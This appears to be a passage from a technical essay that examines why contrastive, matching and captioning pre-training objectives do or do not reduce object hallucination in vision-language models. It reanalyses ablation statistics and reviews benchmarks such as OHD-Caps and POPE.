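Contrary to what Dai and colleagues expected, the contrastive and matching losses did not help, even though both teach a model to distinguish texts that belong to an image from texts that don't. Hard-negative matching in particular resembles practice at spotting hallucinations, because the false text is plausible for the image but wrong. They think the losses failed because they treat the image and the text as wholes. A model can match a text about a kitchen to a picture of a kitchen without checking whether the picture contains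 a microwave, but a decoder needs to know which objects are there. They tested this idea with the word-patch loss and took its slightly lower scores as support.

That support is weak because it rests on about 15 captions out of 5,000. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that word-level alignment is crucial to reducing hallucination. That claim may refer partly to another loss in the paper, which trains the model to fill in hidden object words, but the word-patch contrastive result is not enough to support it.

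### Which differences are larger than chance

A score from 5,000 images would come out slightly differently on another 5,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the size of this sampling error for AI benchmarks. When each of $n$ test items counts as either a hit or a miss, and a share $p$ are hits, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.116 \times 0.884}{5000}} \approx 0.0045$$

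The baseline's 11.6% on COCO therefore has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. A difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The standard error of the difference between two copies of the model on COCO is about 0.64 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.25 points in each direction. None of the COCO differences in the table is that large. The interval for captioning's gain of 0.7 points runs from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 1.9.

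The standard errors are larger on the out-of-domain images, which are only part of the 4,500-image NoCaps validation set. A score of 33.5% would have a standard error of 0.7 points with all 4,500 images and 1.5 points with 1,000. The best of the contrastive and matching copies beat the baseline by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Captioning beat the baseline by 19 points, which is about ten standard errors of the difference even with only 1,000 images, so sampling error can't explain it.

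These intervals are too wide in one respect, because all the copies described the same images, and an image that is hard for one is probably hard for the others. Miller recommends comparing such models item by item. Images where both copies hallucinate, or neither does, then cancel out, and the standard error of the difference in hallucinated captions is roughly the square root of the number of images where the copies disagree. The word-patch copy's lead of 15 captions would be significant at the 95% level if it and the baseline disagreed on fewer than 59 of the 5,000 images. This seems unlikely, since the word-patch copy would have to hallucinate on about 540 of the 580 images where the baseline did. Captioning's lead of 35 captions would be significant with fewer than 319 disagreements. That would require about 400 images where both it and the baseline hallucinated, which is believable.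 The paper gives only the totals, so readers can't check how often the copies disagreed.

Two runs of the same training recipe produce slightly different models because of the order of the data and other random choices, and Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs. The table still allows a rough estimate of this noise if we assume that contrastive and matching losses make no difference, so that its first five rows amount to five runs of one recipe. Their COCO scores have a standard deviation of 0.17 points. Captioning's 10.9% is about four standard deviations below their average, so on that assumption its small gain on COCO is probably real. The word-patch copy is only about one and a half standard deviations below the average, which could be noise. However, five runs are few, and whether contrastive and matching losses make a difference is part of what the comparison is meant to test.

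The word-patch loss beat the baseline on both sets of images and on both CIDEr and CHAIR, but all of those scores come from a single trained model, and one lucky run would improve them together. A separate pair of runs provides better evidence. Dai and colleagues also added the word-patch loss to a copy pre-trained on CC3M with captioning and the task of filling in hidden object words. CHAIR-s fell from 9.0% to 8.8% on COCO and from 13.1% to 12.5% out of domain. These changes are in the same direction as before and about the same size. The direction would agree half the time even if the loss did nothing, so this is only a hint of a small benefit.

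These margins also apply to the finding of "no effect". For the ordinary contrastive loss on COCO, the unpaired interval runs from a reduction of 1.2 points to an increase of 1.4, so the experiment could have missed a one-tenth reduction in the hallucination rate. It does make a large improvement from this loss unlikely. Large improvements were possible, since replacing a CLIP encoder that uses 32-pixel patches with one of about the same size that uses 16-pixel patches lowered CHAIR-s from 17.9% to 14.7%, ten times the change from the word-patch loss.

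### An encoder that already had its contrastive training

The baseline's encoder had already received contrastive training on 400 million pairs in CLIP, although its row is labelled "none". CC3M adds less than 1% to that number. The extra training may also have been too easy to teach the encoder much, because a batch of 1,024 compares each true text with only 1,023 others, down from 32,767 in CLIP. An encoder trained on the harder task will probably get most of these right from the start, which leaves little error to learn from.

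So the experiment shows that a little more contrastive training doesn't help an encoder that has already had a lot of it. It doesn't show whether the first 400 million pairs reduced hallucination, because every model compared had an encoder already trained on them.

The trial of eight encoders is a little more informative here because two of them were object detectors, which learn from labelled boxes around objects rather than from a contrastive loss. The model hallucinated in 12.9% of COCO captions and 41.1% of out-of-domain captions with the better detector, and in 13.2% and 36.6% with the largest of CLIP's convolutional encoders (an older type of network than ViT). The contrastively trained encoder therefore did about as well on familiar objects and better on unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with a real benefit from contrastive training on broad web data. But the CLIP encoder also had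 401 million parameters to the detector's 60 million, and Dai and colleagues offer another reason for the gap: a detector passes on only the objects it has found, so the decoder receives nothing about the rest of the image and can't correct the detector's mistakes.

The ablation did not test matching alone or matching together with captioning. The second gap matters more because BLIP combines the two, and matching could help its decoder through the shared cross-attention layers. The ablation shows only that adding matching to a contrastive loss made no visible difference after ordinary fine-tuning.

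### Only captioning gives the decoder practice

Before the experiment, BERT had learned only from text, by predicting missing words from the words on both sides. It had not been trained to caption images or to generate sentences from left to right. In the baseline and the four contrastive and matching copies, the decoder learned captioning only from COCO's 82,000 images. In the captioning copy, the decoder first trained on captioning 3 million other images, about 37 times as many.

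The comparison therefore confounds the objective with the part of the model that gets trained. Captioning might have done best because predicting words produces a better vision encoder than comparing vectors does. It might equally have done best because the decoder was trained at length on the exact task in the test, in which case any objective that trained it this way would have done as well.

Separating the encoder's contribution from the decoder's would take further runs. One could pre-train on CC3M with captioning, replace the decoder with a fresh BERT, and fine-tune on COCO as usual. Any remaining gain would come from the encoder. One could also freeze the encoder during the captioning stage, so that any gain would come from the decoder. Dai and colleagues report neither experiment.

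The design does rule out the simpler explanation that the model just needed to see more kinds of image. The contrastive copies trained on the same 3 million images and texts as the captioning copy, but hallucinated as much as the baseline. All of them had information about unfamiliar objects in their training data, but only the captioning copy could use it to write better captions. This suggests that the weak point was the link between the image vectors and the words, and that contrastive training with these settings did little to strengthen it.

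Every copy also had some captioning training, since fine-tuning on COCO uses the captioning loss. The COCO scores therefore have the same limitation as the contrastive rows, because they show how much additional captioning training helps a decoder that has been fine-tuned on 82,000 images of the same kind. If that fine-tuning is nearly enough for COCO's everyday objects, a gain of 0.7 points is about what one would expect.

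### How much of the gain is vocabulary

A decoder that learns to caption only from COCO gets little or no training in linking out-of-domain objects to their names. The baseline described a photograph of a large printer with paper coming out of it as "A pair of scissors sitting on top of a piece of paper." The word "printer" surely appeared in BERT's pre-training text, but the decoder had not been trained to produce it from an image, so it named an object that COCO's captions do mention. CHAIR counts the scissors as a hallucination, just as it would count an invented object added to a correct description.

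CC3M contains many of the missing names, and the CIDEr scores, which depend heavily on rare words, suggest that the decoder learned them. After captioning pre-training, CIDEr rose by 32 points on the out-of-domain images and by less than 2 on COCO. For a photograph of an accordion, a model with a CLIP encoder and no captioning pre-training wrote "A close up of a guitar case on the ground." A copy pre-trained on CC3M with captioning and the hidden-word task wrote "A close up of a black and white accordion." That copy still described a small muffin with red spread as a cup of coffee with cranberry sauce.

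The COCO scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement depends on unfamiliar objects. Captioning pre-training lowered CHAIR-s by 57% on the out-of-domain images (from 33.5 to 14.5) but by only 6% on COCO (from 11.6 to 10.9). If the model had become better at sticking to what it sees, whatever the subject, we would expect proportionally similar reductions, and COCO's rate would have dropped to about 5%. A general improvement of 6% would account for 2 of the 19 points gained out of domain. Even the top of the confidence interval for COCO, a gain of 1.9 points, would account for fewer than 6. Most of the gain seems to come from practice with objects, or kinds of picture, that COCO doesn't cover. The estimate assumes that errors on the two sets are equally easy to remove, which may well be wrong, since those left after fine-tuning on COCO could be harder to remove.

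Vocabulary, in the narrow sense of knowing the right name, may not explain all of the remainder. CHAIR's categories for NoCaps are broad, so calling an accordion a guitar may well not count as a hallucination, since both are musical instruments. The mistakes that disappeared must mostly have been larger than confusing one instrument with another. When Dai and colleagues used captioning pre-training on Visual Genome, a collection of short captions that each describe one part of an image, out-of-domain CHAIR-s fell to 13.9% while CIDEr rose only to 62.8. A model can evidently name fewer wrong objects without learning to match people's descriptions of the right ones, for example by writing "musical instrument" for the accordion.

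Either way, this result is useful for anyone who wants fewer hallucinations on unfamiliar images, but it is weaker evidence about the objective itself. Labelling a printer as a pair of scissors because training never covered printers is a different error from adding a fork to a plate of broccoli because forks usually appear with plates. On COCO, where the vocabulary is adequate and most errors should be closer to the second kind, captioning pre-training on CC3M hardly helped.

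### Later experiments

No one seems to have replicated this ablation or published a later experiment that varies all three objectives and counts hallucinations in the generated text. Some studies come close but measure something else. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes a model trained with contrastive, matching and captioning losses together, and reports that the captioning loss improved retrieval, which means finding the right text for an image or the right image for a text. The objectives can therefore help each other, but retrieval scores don't show what the model would write. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) studies hallucination, but it tests whether contrastive and matching models can pick an image's correct caption from among 27 incorrect ones, not whether they help a decoder write one.

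The nearest later comparison is *OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The team's earlier vision encoder, OpenVision, was trained with contrastive and captioning losses together. For OpenVision 2, they removed the text encoder, and the contrastive loss with it, and trained on captioning alone. They then connected each encoder to a large language model using two standard LVLM recipes and tested the results on POPE. This avoids two weaknesses of the older ablation. The captioning-only encoder had no contrastive training of its own, and a language model replaced the pre-training decoder in the test.

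Dropping the contrastive loss made almost no difference to POPE scores. With one recipe and the smaller images, captioning alone scored 87.1 and both losses together scored 86.4. With the other recipe, the scores were 87.6 and 87.8. Across the six pairs of models that match in encoder size, image size and recipe, captioning alone scored higher in three and lower in three, ranging from 0.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Errors in POPE's labels could produce differences of that size.

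Liu and colleagues wanted to train encoders more efficiently, and they changed more than the objective. OpenVision 2 learned from a newer set of machine-written captions, and its decoder saw only about a third of the image vectors during pre-training. If the better captions raised its scores, they could have masked a drop caused by removing the contrastive objective. Both encoders were also trained on captioning, so the comparison can't show what captioning contributes. As in the older result, adding a contrastive loss to a model that already learns from captioning changes object hallucination very little, at least when the test uses questions about objects rather than image descriptions.

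## What contrastive training misses about objects

Dai and colleagues thought their contrastive runs failed because the loss compares whole images with whole texts. The arithmetic of a single batch shows how that could happen.

### Sorting a batch by gist

CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Before training, the model treats every text in a batch as about equally likely to match a given image, so the loss for that image is about the natural logarithm of 32,768, or 10.4. If one web text in 1,000 is about a kitchen, a model that recognises only kitchens can narrow the candidates for a photograph of a kitchen to about 34 texts, the true one and 33 others. This lowers the loss to 3.5, a reduction of two-thirds, even though the model hasn't identified the refrigerator or the sink in the photograph.

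The model needs details to rule out the other 33 texts, but almost any detail is enough. Those texts may mention a restaurant, a brand of tiles or a recipe, and the model can rule many of them out by the size of the room or the style of the photograph. The batch almost never contains a copy of the true text with a microwave added. Suppose that one image in 1,000 has such a near-copy in its batch. A model that can't tell the two texts apart has an extra loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on that image and none on the other 999, so ignoring microwaves raises its average loss by about 0.0007. The same applies to the colour of the refrigerator, or which side of the sink it stands on. A perfect learner would still check these details, because the optimal score depends on the exact probability of each text. But a real model has limited capacity and training time, and almost anything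 else it could learn would lower the loss more.

These frequencies are invented, but Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that real models need surprisingly little detail to match images with captions. They shuffled the words of COCO and Flickr30K captions, so that "the grass is eating the horse" became "eating the grass horse the", and most models still matched images and captions nearly as well. Cutting the images into nine pieces and rearranging them also had little effect. They argue that contrastive training, which uses this same matching task, does little to make a model learn who is eating whom. On their benchmark, ARO, a model chooses between a correct caption and one with two parts swapped. When the swap involved attributes, CLIP got 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

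This explains errors in attributes and relations better than it explains invented objects. A shuffled caption keeps all its nouns, so a model that ignored word order completely could still give a caption a lower score for mentioning a microwave that isn't in the image. It would fail to do so only if changing the noun barely changed the score. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested for this by comparing CLIP's scores for a concept on images of the same class with and without that concept, and reports a significant risk of high scores when the concept is absent.

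### Finer comparisons and harder negatives

FILIP, a model from 2021, changes how the score compares an image with a text. It keeps the vectors $v_i$ of all the patches and $w_k$ of all $K$ words, finds the best patch for each word, and averages the results:

$$s(x,t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i\, v_i\cdot w_k$$

A second score matches each image patch to its most similar word. Researchers call this late interaction because the image and text encoders work separately until the final comparison. Suppose each of ten words in a true caption has a similarity of 0.30 with its best-matching patch. Adding the false word "microwave", whose best similarity is 0.10, lowers the average over words to 0.282. At a temperature of 0.01, the true caption is then about six times as probable as the false one, so this average can in principle reveal a single false object.

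This works only if no patch resembles "microwave", but the patch vectors of a kitchen also carry information about the rest of the scene. Because the mismatches in a batch are random, the loss rarely penalises a match between "microwave" and a stretch of worktop. That would fit the tiny gains from the word-patch loss in Dai and colleagues' ablation. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) tried a related method, SPARC, which matches each word with a weighted mix of patches. They used the What'sUp test, where a model must tell whether one object is to the left or right of another, and a pair counts only if the model matches both images to the correct captions. In one subset, SPARC got no pairs right, compared with 22.3% for the same setup without word-level matching and 25% for guessing. The test concerns positions, so it is only indirect evidence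 about objects.

SigLIP keeps one vector per image and one per text but replaces the softmax. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ pairs in a batch as a separate yes/no question:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s(x_i,t_j)/\tau+b)\big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one, and the model learns $b$. This is the matching objective's question, put to two separate encoders. Each true pair comes with $N-1$ mismatched ones, so the optimum follows from the same use of Bayes' rule:

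$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau}+b=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}-\log(N-1)$$

Anyone who knows $b$ and $N$ can therefore calculate the ratio on an absolute scale, as with matching.

The mismatched texts are still random, and adding more of them soon stops helping. Zhai and colleagues trained with batches of up to a million image-text pairs and found that performance levelled off at around 32,000. They measured classification and retrieval, which might not reveal better recognition of small objects. But even a huge batch contains few texts that differ from the correct one by a single object.

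To make NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included reordered captions and very similar images as extra negatives. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) report in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that this raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 81% and on its attributes from 63% to 71%. But reordering a caption leaves the same objects in it, so these captions don't train the model to reject an object that isn't there.

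### One true caption among 28

*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, by Liu, Ji and colleagues, introduced OHD-Caps, a benchmark for that skill. It has 500 images each from COCO, Flickr30K and the out-of-domain part of NoCaps. Each image comes with one true caption and 27 altered ones. The researchers used a segmentation model to find the objects in each image, then picked nine absent objects, three by each of POPE's methods (random, popular and adversarial). GPT-4 created 21 false captions by inserting one, two or three objects from the same group of three into the true caption. It created the other six by removing objects or altering details.

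The model passes if the true caption gets the highest score, and guessing would succeed 3.6% of the time. These are the percentages of images on which some of the models passed:

| Model | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| NegCLIP | 32.8 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| CLIP ConvNext-L | 43.4 | 35.8 | 25.0 | 34.7 |
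| Largest SigLIP | 50.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on OHD-Caps | 80.4 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 82.5 |

NegCLIP does twice as well as ViT-B/32, the model it started from, but still fails on most images. The models also differ in size and training data, so SigLIP's lead doesn't show that the sigmoid loss helps. CLIP ConvNext-L comes within five points of the largest SigLIP with less than half the parameters.

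A model can score 19% and still be right in most individual comparisons. If it ranked the true caption above each altered one 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 27 comparisons right for only 19% of images. Some of the altered captions are also not clearly false. Removing the person from a caption about a snowboarder gave "A snowboard glides down the mountain slope", which leaves out the person but adds nothing false. Another edit puts a street barber "under the sky", which could well be true. The benchmark shows that CLIP's score is often insensitive to false objects, but the 81% of images that fail the test are not a measure of how often a model hallucinates.

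### Training on the same kind of mistake

Liu, Ji and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on altered captions for 16,000 other images from COCO and Flickr30K. They put the altered captions $t^{\text{neg}}$ into the contrastive loss alongside the true text $t^+$ and the other texts in the batch $t^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{i2t}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(x,t^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,t^+)/\tau}+\sum_{t^-}e^{s(x,t^-)/\tau}+\sum_{t^{\text{neg}}}e^{s(x,t^{\text{neg}})/\tau}}$$

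This reverses the incentives of the kitchen example. Each image is now compared with 27 near-copies of its caption, and a model that can't tell them from the original has a loss of at least 3.3 (the natural logarithm of 28) on that image. Two smaller loss terms set minimum gaps between scores. One keeps the true caption above all the others, and the other keeps altered captions above unrelated ones, because the altered captions are still partly right.

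The fine-tuning raised ViT-B/32 from 14.3% to 82.5%. Most of the gain came from the new negatives, since the model reached 80.1% without the two extra terms. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.3% to 60.5%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from recognising objects better. The NoCaps images were new to the model, but GPT-4 had altered the training and test captions with the same prompts. Most of the alterations add something, which tends to make the captions longer and sometimes odd. A model could learn to reject many of them without looking at the image, and Liu, Ji and colleagues report no text-only test to rule this out. A larger CLIP also improved from about 20% to 60% with only 160 training images, which suggests that it learned a simple cue.

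*Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) reports a further sign of this, from repeating the fine-tuning on a large CLIP model and measuring how far its vectors moved. The image vectors moved a lot, but by similar amounts whether or not the original model had chosen the right caption. The text vectors moved by different amounts for true and altered captions. A text vector doesn't depend on the image, so at least part of what the model learned seems to be about how altered captions read. LVLMs discard CLIP's text encoder, so that part can't help them.

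### From the encoder to LLaVA

To test the effect on an LVLM, Liu, Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 again with a fine-tuned encoder. They used a larger CLIP model for this, ViT-L/14 at higher resolution, which had gone from 23.3% to 88.8% on OHD-Caps. Their headline result is a rise from 80.2 to 83.2 on NoCaps. This is an F1 score on POPE-style yes/no questions, from a training run that used LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added weights. With full fine-tuning, the score reached 82.0. The full results for the LoRA run show what changed:

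| LLaVA-1.5 on NoCaps questions (%) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 76.7 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 82.6 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 52.3 |

Accuracy rose by 5.9 points, about twice as much as F1. However, the model answered "yes" much less often, and half the correct answers are "no". These figures imply that it answered "yes" for 39% of absent objects before the change and 20% after, but missed more of the objects that were present.

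A model can achieve much of this by answering "yes" less readily, without getting better at detecting objects. Signal detection theory separates the two effects by assuming that a model answers "yes" when its evidence for an object passes a cut-off. If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for present and absent objects, the original LLaVA could have reached about 80% accuracy just by raising its cut-off until it too accepted only 20% of absent objects. On that assumption, about four of the six points come from a stricter cut-off and two from better evidence.

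Free descriptions improved less. On COCO, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 58.2% to 56.8%, with little change in length. Even with 5,000 images, sampling error could explain this 1.4-point drop, unless the two models mostly failed on the same images. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share fell from 33.4% to 30.1%. The large gain on OHD-Caps therefore led to a clear gain on yes/no questions but a small one in free descriptions.

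### Scoring the nouns separately

Oh and Hwang dispute that the encoder's limits are the main cause of object hallucination, but one of their reasons relies on a figure that is probably a misprint. The OHD-Caps paper reports that LLaVA's accuracy on COCO questions fell from 85.4% to 81.2% with the fully fine-tuned version of the new encoder. Oh and Hwang take this as a sign that better encoders can make LVLMs worse. However, the precision of 90.9% and recall of 85.1% in the same column imply an accuracy of about 88%.

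Their experiment is more persuasive. They left CLIP as it was and changed only how it scores a caption. A parser extracts the $N$ nouns $n_1,\dots,n_N$, CLIP scores each one against the image, and the final score is the average of these and the score for the whole sentence:

$$F(x,t)=\frac{s(x,t)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x,n_i)}{N+1}$$

On OHD-Caps, this raised an untrained CLIP ViT-L from 22.6% to 62.2% on both COCO and Flickr30K, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. The image vector was unchanged, so it must have contained information that the ordinary score did not use.

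The size of the gain may be misleading, though, because the average can penalise extra nouns even when they are correct. Suppose a sentence scores 0.30 and each noun scores 0.22. The average is 0.247 with two nouns and 0.240 with three, although the third noun fits the image as well as the others. Since 21 of the 27 altered captions add objects, this penalty would favour the true caption. It can't explain the whole gain, because a score that simply favoured fewer nouns would often rank a caption with an object removed highest. Testing captions that add objects present in the image would have measured the effect, but Oh and Hwang don't report such a test.

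They also used the new score to choose training data for LLaVA. The best result was 55.5% accuracy on POPE, compared with 50.6% when using all the data. But guessing gives 50%, the model had not yet had instruction tuning, and the other four filtering levels gave between 50.1% and 51.8%. These results are too close to chance to support any conclusion about hallucination.

The noun scores narrow the earlier claim, because they show that a failure on OHD-Caps doesn't prove that the image vector lacks the relevant object. The encoder may not be good enough, though, since the untrained model still failed on 38% of the COCO images and 53% of the NoCaps images.

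### What the image vectors contain

A more direct test is to train a small classifier on CLIP's vectors instead of relying on its score. Koishigarina and colleagues did this with computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes. CLIP's own score chose correctly between "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. A linear classifier that used only the image vector identified the colour of a given shape correctly 96% of the time, with eight colours to choose from and combinations it had not seen in training. The image vectors therefore contained information about which colour belonged to which shape, but CLIP's text vectors weren't aligned with it. Applying a single linear transformation to the text vectors raised accuracy at choosing the right caption to 95%.

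Real photographs are harder than the artificial scenes, where the classifier's accuracy already dropped from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. The experiment also tested colours rather than the presence of objects. Finally, a classifier trained on labels shows only that the information is available, not that a language model will use it.

An LVLM also receives more than the single vector that CLIP scores. Li, Koh and Du compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder but receives all 576 patch vectors. On one of the left/right tests, CLIP got 1.9% of pairs right and LLaVA got 93.2%. A version of LLaVA trained on only the single summary vector scored 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way on the patch vectors. Fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's data with hard negatives didn't help, although the encoder stayed frozen in that test.

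They then turned LLaVA into a contrastive model, which produces one vector for an image together with a question and another for a caption. After fine-tuning with a contrastive loss, it got 95.1% of the pairs right. Without the question, it got none right. A contrastive loss can evidently train a model to pick out fine details if the model is given the question before it reduces the image to one vector, whereas CLIP has to encode the image without one. However, this model started from LLaVA, so it had already learned to generate text about images.

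### Testing LLaVA's parts one at a time

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested each part of LLaVA separately to find the source of hallucination. When they gave the language model a written list of the objects in an image, it answered almost 100% of POPE questions correctly. With the image itself, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA got 85% to 87%. They conclude that the language model is reliable when it has the right information. The test is very easy, though, because the answer is in the list, and the model has no opportunity to add a plausible but absent object, such as a fork, to a description.

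To test the encoder, they had CLIP choose between a sentence naming a real object and one naming an absent object. CLIP chose correctly 83% to 87% of the time, and they take this as evidence that the encoder hallucinates. But this again tests CLIP's score, which probably understates what the vectors contain. On the random POPE questions, the larger LLaVA reached 91% with CLIP as its encoder, compared with 83% for CLIP's own score. The projector, the small network between the encoder and the language model, lost little information. Classifiers trained on the vectors before and after it differed by less than 2%.

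Jing and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with nearly the same recipe as Liu, Ji and colleagues and retrained LLaVA. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 points on POPE and from 79.7% to 80.7% on the NoCaps questions. The gain was probably smaller than in the earlier study because their original LLaVA did not say "yes" too often. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that it said "yes" to about 45% of the NoCaps questions, compared with 66% in the earlier study. Accuracy on these questions was slightly higher, at 81.3%, when they left the encoder unchanged and gave LLaVA extra training in captioning parts of images.

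Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, trace hallucination more directly to the encoder. When they showed LLaVA-1.5 random noise, it often reported cars, chairs and tables. They attribute this to the encoder's bias towards common objects, but a language prior could produce the same answers. They also found that tiny changes to an image, designed to lower CLIP's similarity score, sharply reduced LLaVA's POPE score. This shows that errors in the encoder affect the model's answers, although ordinary photographs don't contain such changes.

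In newer LVLMs, some information about errors survives even in the language model's internal state. *CLOSE* (2026) applies a linear scorer to this state as the model begins to name an object, and the scorer works best about halfway through the layers. In tests on models including Qwen3-VL-8B, the scorer placed 68% to 82% of confident hallucinations among the 35% of mentions it rated riskiest, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also affirmed when asked. The scorer may be detecting the model's uncertainty rather than evidence from the image, but in either case the internal state contains a usable warning when the model writes the false word.

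## Image-text matching as a training loss and as a judge of captions

A matching head takes a finished caption and an image and outputs the probability that they match, so it could catch an invented microwave that a contrastive score misses. How well it catches such errors depends largely on the false captions it was trained on, and even a correct output improves a model's descriptions only if it is used.

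### The joint encoder and its yes/no head

In ALBEF, a text passes through six text-only transformer layers and then through the six layers of the joint network. A special token at the start of the text gathers information from the words and the image patches, and the yes/no head computes the matching probability from that token's final vector.

The word "microwave" still has its own vector when the network combines the text with the image patches, so the network can compare one word with one region before summarising anything. There is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues worked out which parts of an image most affected ALBEF's scores for a phrase such as "green shirt", then used this to pick one of several boxed regions. On the validation images of RefCOCO+, a collection of phrases that refer to particular objects, this method picked the right region 58.5% of the time with the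 matching score and 51.6% with the contrastive score.

Image-text matching is slow because the joint network has to process every pair separately. COCO's 5,000 test images have about 25,000 captions, which makes about 125 million pairs. A contrastive model encodes each image and each text once, then only multiplies vectors to score each pair. BLIP therefore uses contrastive scores to shortlist 256 candidates for each COCO image and matching scores to rank the shortlist.

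### Random mismatches are too easy

When the false texts are chosen at random, matching has the same weakness as contrastive training, because the matching head can reject most of them by the type of scene alone. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) tested two 2019 models whose heads were trained this way, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, on 3,201 handwritten captions for 100 images. The true and false captions differed in one detail, such as a white bowl instead of a teal one. Both models got 48.3% right, slightly below chance.

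The researchers then trained the heads on about 16 million captions that a program had generated from lists of the objects, attributes and relations in each image. Accuracy rose to 66.4% for ViLBERT and 67.9% for VisualBERT.

The newly trained heads evidently learned to catch wrong colours, but the gain hardly carried over to false objects. In another test, where the false captions had one noun replaced by the name of a wrong object, they scored 51.8% and 54.8%. Heads trained on captions with replaced nouns scored 77.0% and 79.0%. This is probably because *HNC* takes its replacement objects from elsewhere in the same picture, so its captions rarely train a model to notice that an object is absent.

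### Hard negatives and what they leave to learn

ALBEF picks false captions from the texts already in the batch, so it doesn't need specially written ones. For each image, it draws one mismatched text with a probability proportional to $e^{s(x,t)/\tau}$, so it picks texts with a high contrastive similarity to the image more often. It draws one mismatched image for each text in the same way. BLIP also uses this method.

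The better the contrastive scores are, the less this method leaves for matching to learn. In a very large batch, where texts occur with frequency $p(t)$, the probability of drawing text $t$ for image $x$ is:

$$q(t\mid x)=\frac{p(t)\,e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}p(t')\,e^{s(x,t')/\tau}}$$

A perfect contrastive score makes $e^{s/\tau}$ equal to $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$ times a factor that depends only on the image. That factor cancels, and so does $p(t)$, which leaves $q(t\mid x)=p(t\mid x)$. The mismatched texts now follow exactly the same distribution as the true ones. With one mismatched text for each true one, the best possible matching probability is:

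$$m(x,t)=\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t\mid x)+q(t\mid x)}=\frac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every text that can occur with the image. Each text appears equally often under both labels, so even a perfect joint network can't do better than chance. ALBEF's hard negative images add a second false pair for each true one, which lowers the constant from one half to one third but makes it no more informative.

Real contrastive scores are imperfect, and matching learns to correct their errors. The odds of a match are $p(t\mid x)/q(t\mid x)$, or how much more often a text occurs with the image than the contrastive score suggests. Suppose a photograph shows an unclear kitchen appliance, and 90% of captions for such an image would mention an oven and 10% a microwave. If the contrastive model scores the two captions equally, each is drawn as a negative half the time. The best matching probability is then 0.9/(0.9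 + 0.5), or 0.64, for the oven and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, for the microwave. If the contrastive model later learns the difference, it draws the captions 90% and 10% of the time, and both matching probabilities move to 0.5. The matching score no longer favours the oven, because the contrastive score already does. In theory, recovering all the evidence requires adding the two scores as log-odds.

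In practice, the matching head learns more than these corrections. BLIP's matching score alone could pick an image's text out of 5,000 random ones 79.8% of the time. It could hardly do this if it contained only what the contrastive score had missed. The derivation assumes a very large batch, but ALBEF's batches held 512 pairs. If one text in 1,000 is about a kitchen, a photograph of a kitchen has another kitchen text in its batch only about 40% of the time. Otherwise, the hardest mismatched text describes a different kind of scene, and the head relearns how to recognise kitchens. BLIP's batches of 2,400 to 2,880 pairs usually contain another kitchen text, but almost never one that differs from the true text by a single object.

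Hard negatives therefore have a limited effect, since small batches make them too easy and good contrastive scores make them uninformative. When Li and colleagues switched ALBEF from random to hard negatives, its scores for retrieval, question answering and two kinds of visual reasoning each rose by about half a point. Adding the contrastive loss had raised the same scores by about two to three points. None of these tests measures hallucination, but the small gains are consistent with Dai and colleagues' ablation, in which hard-negative matching made no visible difference to hallucination.

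### False negatives and rejected paraphrases

Hard negatives also include texts that correctly describe the image. "A dog asleep on a sofa" may come from another photograph and still describe this one, and its high contrastive similarity to the image makes it more likely to be drawn as a negative. If contrastive scores were perfect, every hard negative would be a text that could have come with the image. *Your Negative May not Be True Negative* (2023) points out that methods that look only for the hardest mismatches don't account for this problem.

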